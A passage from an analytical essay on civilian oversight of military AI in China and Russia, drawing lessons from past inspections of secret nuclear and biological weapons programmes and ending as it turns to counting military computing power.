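On paper, the National People's Congress, China's legislature, has considerable authority over the armed forces. It elects the chairman of the state commission, and its Standing Committee supervises the commission's work between annual sessions. The constitution makes the chairman responsible to the legislature but, unlike the government, he doesn't have to report to it on his work. The legislature also approves the defence budget, which The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) puts at 1.91 trillion yuan for 2026, or about $275 billion. The published total doesn't show how much is spent on AI.

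The Standing Committee can also dismiss senior officials. Its power to remove state councillors, who rank just below vice-premiers, is contested, but NPC Observer's *NPC Standing Committee vs. State Councilors* concludes that it is probably constitutional. In practice, the Standing Committee seems to confirm decisions that the party has already made. The authorities announced in January 2026 that they were investigating General Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chairman, and General Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. The Standing Committee did not remove them from their state posts until late August, according to Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026).

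The armed forces also choose some of the legislators who are supposed to supervise them. In June 2025 the Navy Servicemen's Congress dismissed the navy's chief of staff, Li Hanjun, as a deputy to the legislature, according to Erickson and Sharman (2025). At the annual session in March 2026, the military deputies discussed the government's work report in their own group. Xinhua's *NPC deputies from military, armed police review govt work report* (2026) records that they were joined by General Zhang Shengmin, a vice-chairman of the commission and so someone a supervising legislature might have wanted to question. He called on the military to implement Xi's thought on strengthening the armed forces.

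| Body | Formal role | Whom it answers to | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| National People's Congress | Elects the state commission's chairman, supervises the commission and approves the budget | The constitution puts it above the commission, but the party leads both | Appointments, dismissals and a total for defence |
| Military audit office | Checks how the armed forces spend money | The CMC | Occasional general announcements |
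| Military discipline inspection commission | Investigates corruption and disloyalty | The CMC and the party's central discipline body | Some names and brief charges |

The national audit law leaves the CMC to write the rules for auditing the armed forces. But it provides for joint audits by civilian and military auditors when money passes between the two sectors. These could in principle cover a university's contract to build military AI, but no such audit appears to be public.

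Discipline investigators sometimes ask outsiders for help. In July 2023 the commission's equipment department publicly invited reports of corruption in its purchasing since October 2017. This is an example of what McCubbins and Schwartz call a "fire alarm", since a company that lost a rigged tender could complain. But the department asked about matters such as favouritism and leaked secrets. Nobody has published a finding from any of these bodies on whether a military AI system was safe or who had authorised its use.

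Oversight formally exists in China because the legislature has a mandate for it. Of the five criteria, independence is the one it most clearly fails. The public record contains no case of the legislature asking for information on military AI, so outsiders can't tell whether officials would refuse such a request.

### Official statements on human control

In 2018 Chinese diplomats told a UN meeting that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Their definition covered only weapons that were lethal, needed no human intervention, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and could expand their own functions by learning. It would not cover a drone that picks its own targets but obeys a recall signal.

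In a December 2021 position paper, the government went further and argued that weapons should remain under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

These statements are somewhat credible because they fit the party's interests. A leader who claims the final say over every military decision has little reason to let a machine make any of them, or to let subordinates blame a machine. But an officer obeying orders also counts as a human in control, so China could keep a promise of human control without allowing outside scrutiny. China does not appear to have published a domestic rule comparable to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which at least identifies the officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons.

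The PLA's purchasing requests give some reason to question how effective this human control would be in practice. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found that the PLA wants decision-support systems (software that helps commanders choose what to do) partly to make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. An officer may hesitate to overrule software that his superiors bought partly because they doubted his judgement.

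Another request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. If only a few people operated it, they could call off the whole group but could hardly approve each aircraft's actions. The diplomats never promised that a person would approve every action, so the requests are consistent with what they said.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and defence sectors so that each can use the other's technology and resources. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms firms to also make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defence agenda. Deng mainly wanted the arms firms to help the civilian economy, while Xi also wants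 civilian firms and laboratories to help the military. Officials now use the term less often in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the policy's underlying goals.

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to sell to the PLA, even when nobody forces them to. They usually start by bidding for small public contracts. A firm that performs well may gain access to contracts that the PLA awards by invitation, which often have higher profit margins than civilian work. Registered suppliers also get subsidies and a better reputation. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also lists tax incentives.

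Universities also bid for military AI contracts. Some belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of public universities that have worked closely with the PLA for decades, while others are mainly civilian. McFaul and colleagues count 15 such contracts won by Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2023 and 2024, and Chin counts 14 in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. The university's tasks included tracking fast-moving targets and work on a maritime "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons.

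Observers disagree about how well the policy works. American officials have often described fusion as if it had already removed the barriers between civilian laboratories and the PLA. The researchers Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in 2021 that it was still more an ambition than an achievement. McFaul and colleagues' findings support each view in part. Newcomers still face high barriers, and the state protects its own arms firms from competition for major weapons. Yet Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA's missile force a complete combat drone, one of the first known sales of this kind by a firm that wasn't state-owned.

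McFaul and colleagues don't claim that the policy caused such successes. Many of the new suppliers appeared while China's technology industry was growing rapidly anyway, and they might have sought military customers without the policy.

### What procurement notices reveal

The most detailed public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from the PLA's procurement notices, which researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied for several years. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020.

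McFaul and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched for keywords and had a language model check the results, and a person settled disagreements. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. They then looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. When a subsidiary named a parent organisation, they credited its contracts to the parent.

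| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The two figures for state-owned enterprises in the first columns follow from the study's other numbers. A "nontraditional vendor" is a company that doesn't report state ownership. These vendors won the most contracts, but state-owned firms won much more valuable ones. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned enterprise.

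The notices probably overstate the role of newcomers, because the PLA advertises openly to reach companies it doesn't know but can negotiate privately with state-owned firms it has used for decades. The 2,090 notices with a stated price total $535.5 million over two years, or about $268 million a year, which is roughly 0.1 per cent of the 2026 defence budget. The data exclude secret purchases, and nobody outside the Chinese state knows how much AI the PLA buys that way.

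Some of the study's other results should also be read with care. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, about the same share as state-owned firms. McFaul and colleagues treat this as a sign of competition, but the calculation leaves out many losing bids, because it covers only organisations that had won at least twice and each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. The study also reports a 16 per cent rise in notices between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, although its own counts, 1,039 and 1,249, give about 20 per cent.

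Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments more than finished weapons. The PLA wanted software to predict social unrest, detect American ships and submarines, produce and recognise deepfakes, and identify people by their faces or the way they walk. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system.

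The two datasets can't show what share of the PLA's requests led to purchases, because the studies didn't match requests to awards. They also can't show what the PLA put into service. A notice may identify the supplier and price, but it doesn't normally specify which commander may use the software or what happens if the software fails a test.

### Purges as evidence

The purge of the PLA's leadership can look like a very severe form of accountability. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported on 21 September that the party and the armed forces had expelled both generals. CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026) reported that state media cited "exceptionally large sums of money". In May, courts had given two former defence ministers suspended death sentences for corruption. Suyash Desai, an analyst of the Chinese military,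 told Singh that the purge had removed more than 55 per cent of the PLA's top leadership.

The purge also reached the defence industry. In October the party removed 34 people from its Central Committee, and the list in 星島日報's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026) includes 16 military officers. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* identifies others on the list as former heads of state arms companies, and one as a senior official in the office that runs military-civil fusion. The Tribune was repeating a report from the Epoch Times, which is hostile to the party, but the names match the official list. Two of the arms executives had worked for China's main aerospace and shipbuilding groups, which are among the PLA's leading AI suppliers.

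According to Xinhua, the CMC wrote the reports on Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, both former members, and the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, approved them. Only two of the commission's seven members now remain, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who previously led the military's anti-corruption investigations. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that the party promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo in October. The purge is good evidence that Xi can punish his generals, which Feaver's theory treats as part of control. But no body outside the chain of command examined the charges in public or could have rejected them, so the purge is not evidence of oversight.

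Loyalty seems to have mattered as well as money. The Rio Times, citing the Turkish agency Anadolu, reports that the PLA's newspaper accused the two generals of damaging Xi's authority. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* mentions allegations that Zhang Youxia had formed factions.

Corruption inquiries can provide some oversight. An investigator who follows a bribe through a weapons programme may discover that the weapon doesn't work, and the threat of prison may deter other officials from buying it. But an anti-corruption inquiry doesn't deter an honest officer from following orders to use an unsafe targeting model.

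The purges may also be weaker evidence of control than they seem. After the missile force lost its commander in 2023, the party brought in Wang Houbin from the navy to replace him, then expelled Wang in October 2025. A leader with reliable information about his officers would not expect to remove a new commander so soon. Frightened officers may also report less bad news, including failed tests of AI. RSIS takes a more favourable view, that Xi now has more freedom to reshape the PLA. Saunders compares four ways Xi might tighten control and doubts that any would solve the problem.

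### Missing records

The PLA may check its military AI internally and classify the findings, so the lack of public reports doesn't show that no checks take place. Two contracts offer some evidence of internal testing. Beijing Jiaotong University won one to develop software for analysing uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues think the likely purpose was to assess how robust certain systems are. Tsinghua University won the other for software that generates deceptive virtual targets, which might be useful for testing how drones select what to attack.

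However, tests that a military buys for its own use are not civilian oversight. The better evidence that independent oversight is missing is China's published laws, which leave the CMC to organise the auditing and investigation of the armed forces. A secret civilian overseer is conceivable, but the party would have to create a body able to contradict the party's own leader, and the public couldn't be reassured by a body it didn't know existed.

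Public records can also disappear. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers left out citations to individual documents because they are sensitive. The researchers invite readers with questions to contact them, but others can't easily check their reading. Someone who searched the PLA's website today and found nothing might wrongly conclude that the PLA had never asked for these systems. Independent copies made when the notices first appear are therefore valuable evidence.

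### Suppliers as witnesses

A company that is privately owned on paper may still depend on the state. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the nontraditional vendors in their study almost certainly have indirect, informal or hidden state ties. The most successful of these vendors, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build Chinese surveillance systems, until iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021. After the sale, its ultimate owners were iFlytek executives. Sichuan Tengden's founder came from a state aircraft-design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company.

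Even a supplier without such ties has strong reasons to keep quiet. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. A company that embarrassed the PLA could also lose its chance at invitation-only contracts. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced evidence because the company could sue its customer. A Chinese developer would struggle to bring a similar case, because Chinese administrative courts can't hear challenges to acts of state in national defence.

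Suppliers can still be useful sources of information even though they aren't independent. Two of the vendors in the study, the satellite-data company PIESAT and the drone maker JOUAV, are listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and have to publish information for investors. Beijing Magicode advertises that several branches of the PLA use its combat simulations for training and war games. Companies have reason to exaggerate their sales, so such a claim needs support from a contract notice or another source. An announcement that a product had failed or that the PLA had cancelled an order would deserve more trust. Both kinds of statement could help show what the PLA bought, but the supplier may not know who is allowed to use the software or for what.

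### Russia

Much of this reasoning also applies to Russia. In 2025 a court sentenced Timur Ivanov, a former deputy defence minister, to 13 years in prison for embezzlement, which shows that the Kremlin can punish defence officials but not that anyone independent oversees them. Andrei Kartapolov, a general and former deputy defence minister, has chaired the lower house's defence committee since 2021. Missing records are even weaker evidence there, because Russia classifies a large part of its budget and lets the defence ministry hide many of its purchases. But the war in Ukraine gives outsiders physical evidence that they lack for China. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia computing module in a Russian drone that could search for targets on its own. Engineers can work out from the wreckage what such a drone could do, but not who authorised it to choose a target.

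## What did inspectors of earlier secret weapons programmes learn?

Since the 1960s, inspectors have investigated secret nuclear and biological programmes whose owners wanted to show them as little as possible. They usually began with a declaration, in which a government stated what it had and where. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed sites. Completeness is much harder to test, because a missing item could be anywhere, including at a site they are already inspecting.

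| Programme | What the government claimed | What inspectors could see | What they missed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Dimona reactor, 1961–1969 | Peaceful research | The reactor and most buildings, for about a day at a time | An underground plant for extracting plutonium | A technician's testimony and photographs |
| The Soviet Union's Biopreparat, 1991–1994 | Medicines, vaccines and defensive research | Laboratories that the hosts had cleaned | Much of the weapons work, and every military site | Two senior defectors |
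| Iraq, before and after 1991 | Peaceful nuclear research and no biological weapons | Declared buildings before the war, almost anything after it | Secret weapons work, and later the fact that Iraq had given it up | A lost war, import records, a defector and seized papers |
| South Africa, 1991–1993 | A full list of nuclear material, at first with no mention of bombs | Plants, material and years of operating records | Six bombs that no longer existed | An announcement by the president |

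### The hidden plant at Dimona

Israel built a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with secret French help. According to Cohen and Burr (2015), US officials first heard of the project in the summer of 1960, when an American corporate official talked to diplomats in Tel Aviv. That December, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion gave Israel's parliament, the Knesset, the same cover story that the Americans heard, saying that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science.

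President Kennedy demanded regular visits to the reactor. In 1963 he warned Israel's leaders that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" if he couldn't get reliable information about it, according to the National Security Archive.

The visitors were mainly looking for a chemical separation plant. A reactor creates plutonium inside its fuel, and such a plant must extract the plutonium before it can be used in a bomb. Dimona's plant had six storeys underground, and no American team ever found it. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes how the staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. Dimona's director told the 1965 team that used fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel never returned any. In 1966 the hidden plant began producing weapons-grade plutonium. In April 1967 an American team reported that no separation plant was "in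 existence or under construction" at Dimona. About a month later, Israel assembled its first nuclear devices.

The visitors had too little time and too few rights. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) recounts that the State Department wanted the January 1965 team to have two full days on site, the operating records, its own measurements of what the reactor had produced, and an account of where any plutonium had gone. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol refused, insisting that the Americans were guests, not inspectors. The team got ten hours and didn't see inside every building. In *Memorandum on Dimona Inspection and Nuclear Proliferation in the Near East*, State Department official Read (1965) conceded that the visit was less detailed than desirable, but the team was still confident in its conclusions.

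The operating records could have pointed to a hidden plant. A reactor of Dimona's type makes roughly a gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day. At the 24 megawatts Israel declared, 250 days of operation would yield about 6 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. With accurate records, an inspector could have worked out how much plutonium the fuel contained and asked to see it. Israel might have forged the records. Cohen and Burr repeat a claim by the journalist Seymour Hersh, based on anonymous Israeli sources, that visitors saw a fake control room. But forged records would also have had to match samples of the fuel, which the visitors had no right to take.

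Repeating the visits didn't solve the problem, because each visit had much the same limits and each team could miss the same thing. American teams went to Dimona eight or nine times between 1961 and 1969 (Cohen and Burr have published both figures). Similarly, a reader learns little from an oversight committee's twentieth clean report if the committee may be captured.

Officials in Washington had better information. In December 1960 a joint intelligence committee had reported that the project included a separation plant, but later estimates treated the plant as one Israel had not yet decided to build. In March 1967 a State Department memorandum relayed a report from sources in Tel Aviv that the plant was finished or nearly finished. It is unclear whether the team that visited the next month knew about the memorandum.

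American intelligence had concluded by the 1970s that Israel had nuclear weapons, but the public did not learn how Israel made them until The Sunday Times published *Revealed* (1986). The newspaper's source, Mordechai Vanunu, had worked as a technician in the underground complex at Dimona for nearly ten years and had secretly photographed it. Francis Perrin, a former head of France's atomic energy commission, confirmed that Dimona had been a weapons project from the start. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

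### A weapons programme inside a drugs agency

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large one, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The Soviet Union then joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. It violated the convention for more than 15 years, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

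Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, officially a civilian agency for medicines and vaccines. Alibek, the agency's former first deputy chief, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that its main function was to develop and produce weapons from dangerous viruses, toxins and bacteria. The wider network had more than 40 sites. The ministries of health and agriculture and the Academy of Sciences also took part.

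The civilian cover gave every visible object an innocent explanation. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and a sealed laboratory protects its staff in either case. Military officers, including Colonel Alibek, worked under civilian titles. The arrangement also removed potential critics. In another country, a health ministry might have asked why the army needed so much anthrax, but the Soviet health ministry took part in the programme and so had a reason to keep it secret. State–producer fusion in AI could have the same effect if the bodies best able to recognise a military project all depended on it.

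Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. His obituary in The Guardian (2001) said Western officials knew little about him and at first treated his story with caution. Alibek confirmed Pasechnik's account after reaching the United States in 1992. Both men had an interest in seeming important, and they came from the same agency, so their accounts weren't fully independent. But Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that there had been an offensive programme.

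British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They found cleaned laboratories and sterilised equipment, and heard denials, according to CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, a brief secondary account. But at a virus institute in Siberia, a scientist let slip that colleagues were working on smallpox, which the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow. The hosts had an explanation for each building, and the visitors left with strong suspicions but no proof of what the buildings were for.

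In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to more thorough visits, in which teams could go to non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Western experts visited several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to American and British ones, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three countries left access to military laboratories for a later stage, which they never reached as they argued over reciprocity and commercial secrets. The process had stalled by the mid-1990s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet biological weapons program*, conclude that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that the programme had ended.

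Officials could clean a laboratory before a visit, so the best physical evidence came from outside it. In 1979 at least 64 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team under the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had spent the day the anthrax was released in a narrow strip directly downwind of a military laboratory.

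### Two countries that had disarmed

In the 1980s Iraq accurately declared much of its nuclear material to inspectors while it pursued a bomb elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not make them, regularly inspected the declared material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the secret work went on in adjacent buildings. The IAEA's standard agreement focused on declared sites. Experts say this was partly because the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret sites, and thought wider access would be politically unacceptable.

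After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, large magnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September, inspectors found papers on bomb design in Baghdad and refused to give them back, so Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

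Iraq also denied having made biological weapons. Inspectors couldn't find any, so they added up Iraq's purchases. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. About 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had loaded the agents into bombs and missile warheads, and led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents at a chicken farm.

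By then Iraq had very little left to hide. It had destroyed its stocks in 1991, secretly and without adequate records, so it couldn't prove they were gone. Iraq had lied for years, and few governments would take its word. Inspectors made more than 700 visits between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search team later found none either.

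South Africa had also destroyed its weapons before inspectors arrived, but it had kept the important records. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that autumn, without mentioning that some of the uranium came from six finished bombs. The list could still be complete, because the agreement covered nuclear material, not its past uses. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993.

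Inspectors checked the list against the history of the plant that had enriched the uranium. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the type that bombs need, and leaves behind depleted waste, or "tails". The uranium-235 in the product and tails must add up to the amount that entered the plant, so a shortfall could mean that someone has hidden bomb material.

A small measuring error can hide a lot of uranium, however. Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and makes a product of 90 per cent with tails of 0.3 per cent. Each kilogram of product leaves about 217 kilograms of tails. If inspectors misjudge the tails by just 0.02 percentage points, they misplace about 43 grams of uranium-235 per kilogram of product. Over 500 kilograms of product that comes to about 22 kilograms, close to the 25 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one weapon. (These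 are illustrative figures, not South Africa's.)

South Africa's accounts showed apparent gaps at first, which inspectors narrowed by going through years of operating logs. Weapons specialists joined the inspectors after de Klerk's speech, and the government let the team go anywhere within reason. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with South Africa's declaration. This was much stronger evidence than Iraq could offer, though it didn't prove that South Africa had kept nothing back. A military that deletes its computing logs could end up in Iraq's position, unable to show that it had stopped a project even if it had.

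### Tips and return visits

Iraq and Dimona both show why inspectors need people who can tell them where to look. Baker finds that the IAEA identifies suspected secret sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which rely partly on spies and defectors. But informants can lie, so a tip is most useful when someone has the right to go and check it. An Iraqi defector code-named "Curveball" told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the US government presented his story to the Security Council in February 2003. He later admitted that he had invented it.

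After its failure in Iraq, the IAEA gained more of that right. Under an extra agreement called an Additional Protocol, inspectors can ask to take samples at almost any location in a country. When they took samples at three suspected sites in Iran, they found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Under the older agreements alone, the IAEA had missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

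Return visits work best when each one produces a detailed statement that a later visit can contradict. Baker gives an example from Syria, which said it had bought a large quantity of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms. The shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. The contradiction emerged only because Syria had to explain the purchase. The Dimona teams returned often, but they had no records to compare with what the director told them.

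### Protecting secrets during an inspection

A country that keeps its promises may still have good reasons to limit what inspectors see. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for 13 years and watched every truck that left. They did not need to enter the factory, because they were only concerned with things large enough to hold a banned missile.

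The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes them as externally identical, and inspectors certainly couldn't tell them apart inside a closed launch canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one. Plutonium gives off neutrons that pass through the canister, so inspectors counted them with a detector placed at agreed positions beside the canister. Three warheads produce a different pattern of neutrons from one, so inspectors compared the pattern with earlier measurements of known missiles. The detector didn't record the neutrons' energies, so it revealed little about how the warheads worked.

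Sometimes the measurement inspectors need would also reveal a weapon's design. Gamma rays from a warhead, for example, can show the exact composition of its plutonium. An information barrier deals with this by sealing the detector and a simple computer in a box. The computer checks the measurement against agreed limits, such as whether the object contains more than a set amount of weapons-grade plutonium. The box shows only a green light for yes or a red light for no, so nobody sees the measurement itself.

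Both sides then have to trust the box. The warhead's owner fears that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector fears that it will show green whatever is inside. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together, but inspectors have never used one under a treaty.

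In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that avoids recording the secret. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector checks whether an object matches a genuine warhead, such as one the inspector picked from a deployed missile.

1. Technicians prepare to fire neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors, in which the neutrons create tiny bubbles. The pattern of bubbles would normally form an image of the design.
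2. Beforehand, the owner secretly puts bubbles into each detector to form the negative of that image. If the genuine warhead would add 1,800 bubbles at one spot, the owner puts in 3,200. If it would add 4,000 at another, the owner puts in 1,000.
3. The inspector decides at random which bank goes behind which object.
4. The technicians fire the neutrons. Behind a genuine warhead, every detector ends up with about 5,000 bubbles, so the inspector sees only a flat result with some random scatter.
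5. If a fake adds 2,600 bubbles at the first spot, that detector shows 5,800. Ordinary scatter around 5,000 is only about 70, so the fake stands out.

The owner could prepare a bank to suit the fake warhead, but it would give the wrong total if the inspector put it behind the genuine one. A cheating owner therefore has at most an even chance of escaping detection in each round, and less than one chance in a thousand over ten rounds. In 2016 researchers tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes.

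Information barriers and the 2014 method test whether a claim about the object in front of the inspector is correct. They cannot show that a country has no other warheads hidden elsewhere. Checking for hidden warheads still depends on satellites, informants, records and the right to look in unexpected places.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Baker's 2023 study was an early attempt to apply the nuclear record to AI. Baker argued that, with enough preparation, states could verify rules on the largest training runs, and that most of the difficulties would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control had overcome. To prepare, engineers need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing data or software, and governments need to start with a modest system that they can easily strengthen later, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

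The study's main evidence is that the best widely used system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because few countries have tried to cheat under the strongest systems, and undetected cheating would not be counted as a known failure. The IAEA is also often unable to reach a verdict. For 2021, it had not finished assessing whether undeclared nuclear activity existed in 60 of the 132 countries with both types of agreement.

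The political precedent has also weakened. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Their sample goes back to 1817, so that share is a poor guide to what modern states would accept. The recent trend is more worrying. Countries made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

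*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places advanced computing between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a silo, but an outside observer can't tell whether it is training a medical model or a military one. Biopreparat is therefore a better warning for AI inspectors than the missile treaties, because inspectors who had found its buildings still had to work out what was being done inside them.

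The comparison is weakest for software. Accounting for South Africa's uranium worked because each kilogram could be in only one place, whereas a model can be copied. Computing also leaves nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors collected in Iran. Once an operator has deleted the logs, inspectors can't distinguish a chip that helped train a targeting model from any other. They can still count chips, but guarding a factory gate, which can stop every missile from leaving, wouldn't prevent someone from sending a model over a network.

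*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* adds that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because the IAEA already inspects commercial nuclear plants and international inspectors visit private chemical factories. The nuclear powers volunteered their civilian plants for inspection to ease fears of commercial disadvantage. AI companies may resist inspection more strongly, since their most valuable secrets are inside the machines inspectors would want to examine.

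The speed of AI development is a more serious problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that chemical weapons inspection procedures from 1997 largely still work, while AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. They also estimate that a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for an international inspector. An AI inspectorate could therefore have all the access it asked for and still be unable to inspect competently. Baker's focus on training is also outdated because, as Daley points out, models can now gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer a question, without another training run.

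Daley mainly argues that better monitoring may make an agreement harder to reach. Inspectors can use AI to learn more from their data, including things the inspected country never meant to reveal, such as how quickly it can expand its computing power. That country then restricts the data. The other side becomes less certain that the country is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from the science of detecting explosions, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

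Information barriers might slow this cycle by limiting what each side can learn, though nobody has yet shown that they would work against a determined state across a whole computing industry. Daley also assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's advances, but a country that expects a lasting lead from winning the race has little reason to agree to any of this.

A nuclear inspection, however thorough, would have left out much of what civilian oversight requires. When South Africa dismantled its bombs, President de Klerk appointed a retired professor, Wynand Mouton, to audit the work. Mouton came from outside the armed forces and could check the bomb-makers' figures, but he reported to de Klerk, and parliament heard about the bombs only after they were gone. The IAEA later confirmed where the uranium was. It had no reason to ask who could have ordered the use of the bombs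 or why legislators had not known about them.

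## Can the computing power available to a military be counted?

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips a country has and find many of its largest data centres, but public evidence doesn't show how much of that computing power its armed forces can use. Chips are in some ways easier to inventory than uranium, because they are separate objects, very few factories can make them, and manufacturers can give each one a serial number. But a military can also use chips it doesn't own by renting time on a cloud company's machines.

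Chips also differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, based on the speed of the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. A chip 2.5 times as fast as the H100 counts as 2.5.

### How to build an inventory

No international inventory of AI chips exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could create one. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction and wants governments to halt its development.

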